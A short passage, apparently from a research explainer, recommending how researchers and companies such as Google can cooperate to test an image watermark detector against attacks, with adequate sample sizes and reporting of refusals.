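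Contacting the company can also improve the test. Outsiders who follow the rules of Google's detector website will struggle to test thousands of images. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies pay for reports of weaknesses under clear rules, or assign staff to handle requests from researchers. With temporary permission to run more checks, researchers could test several hundred attacked images, the same images before the attack, and a few thousand unmarked ones. If a company refuses, researchers should report the refusal, because it helps to explain a small sample and an unknown false positive rate.
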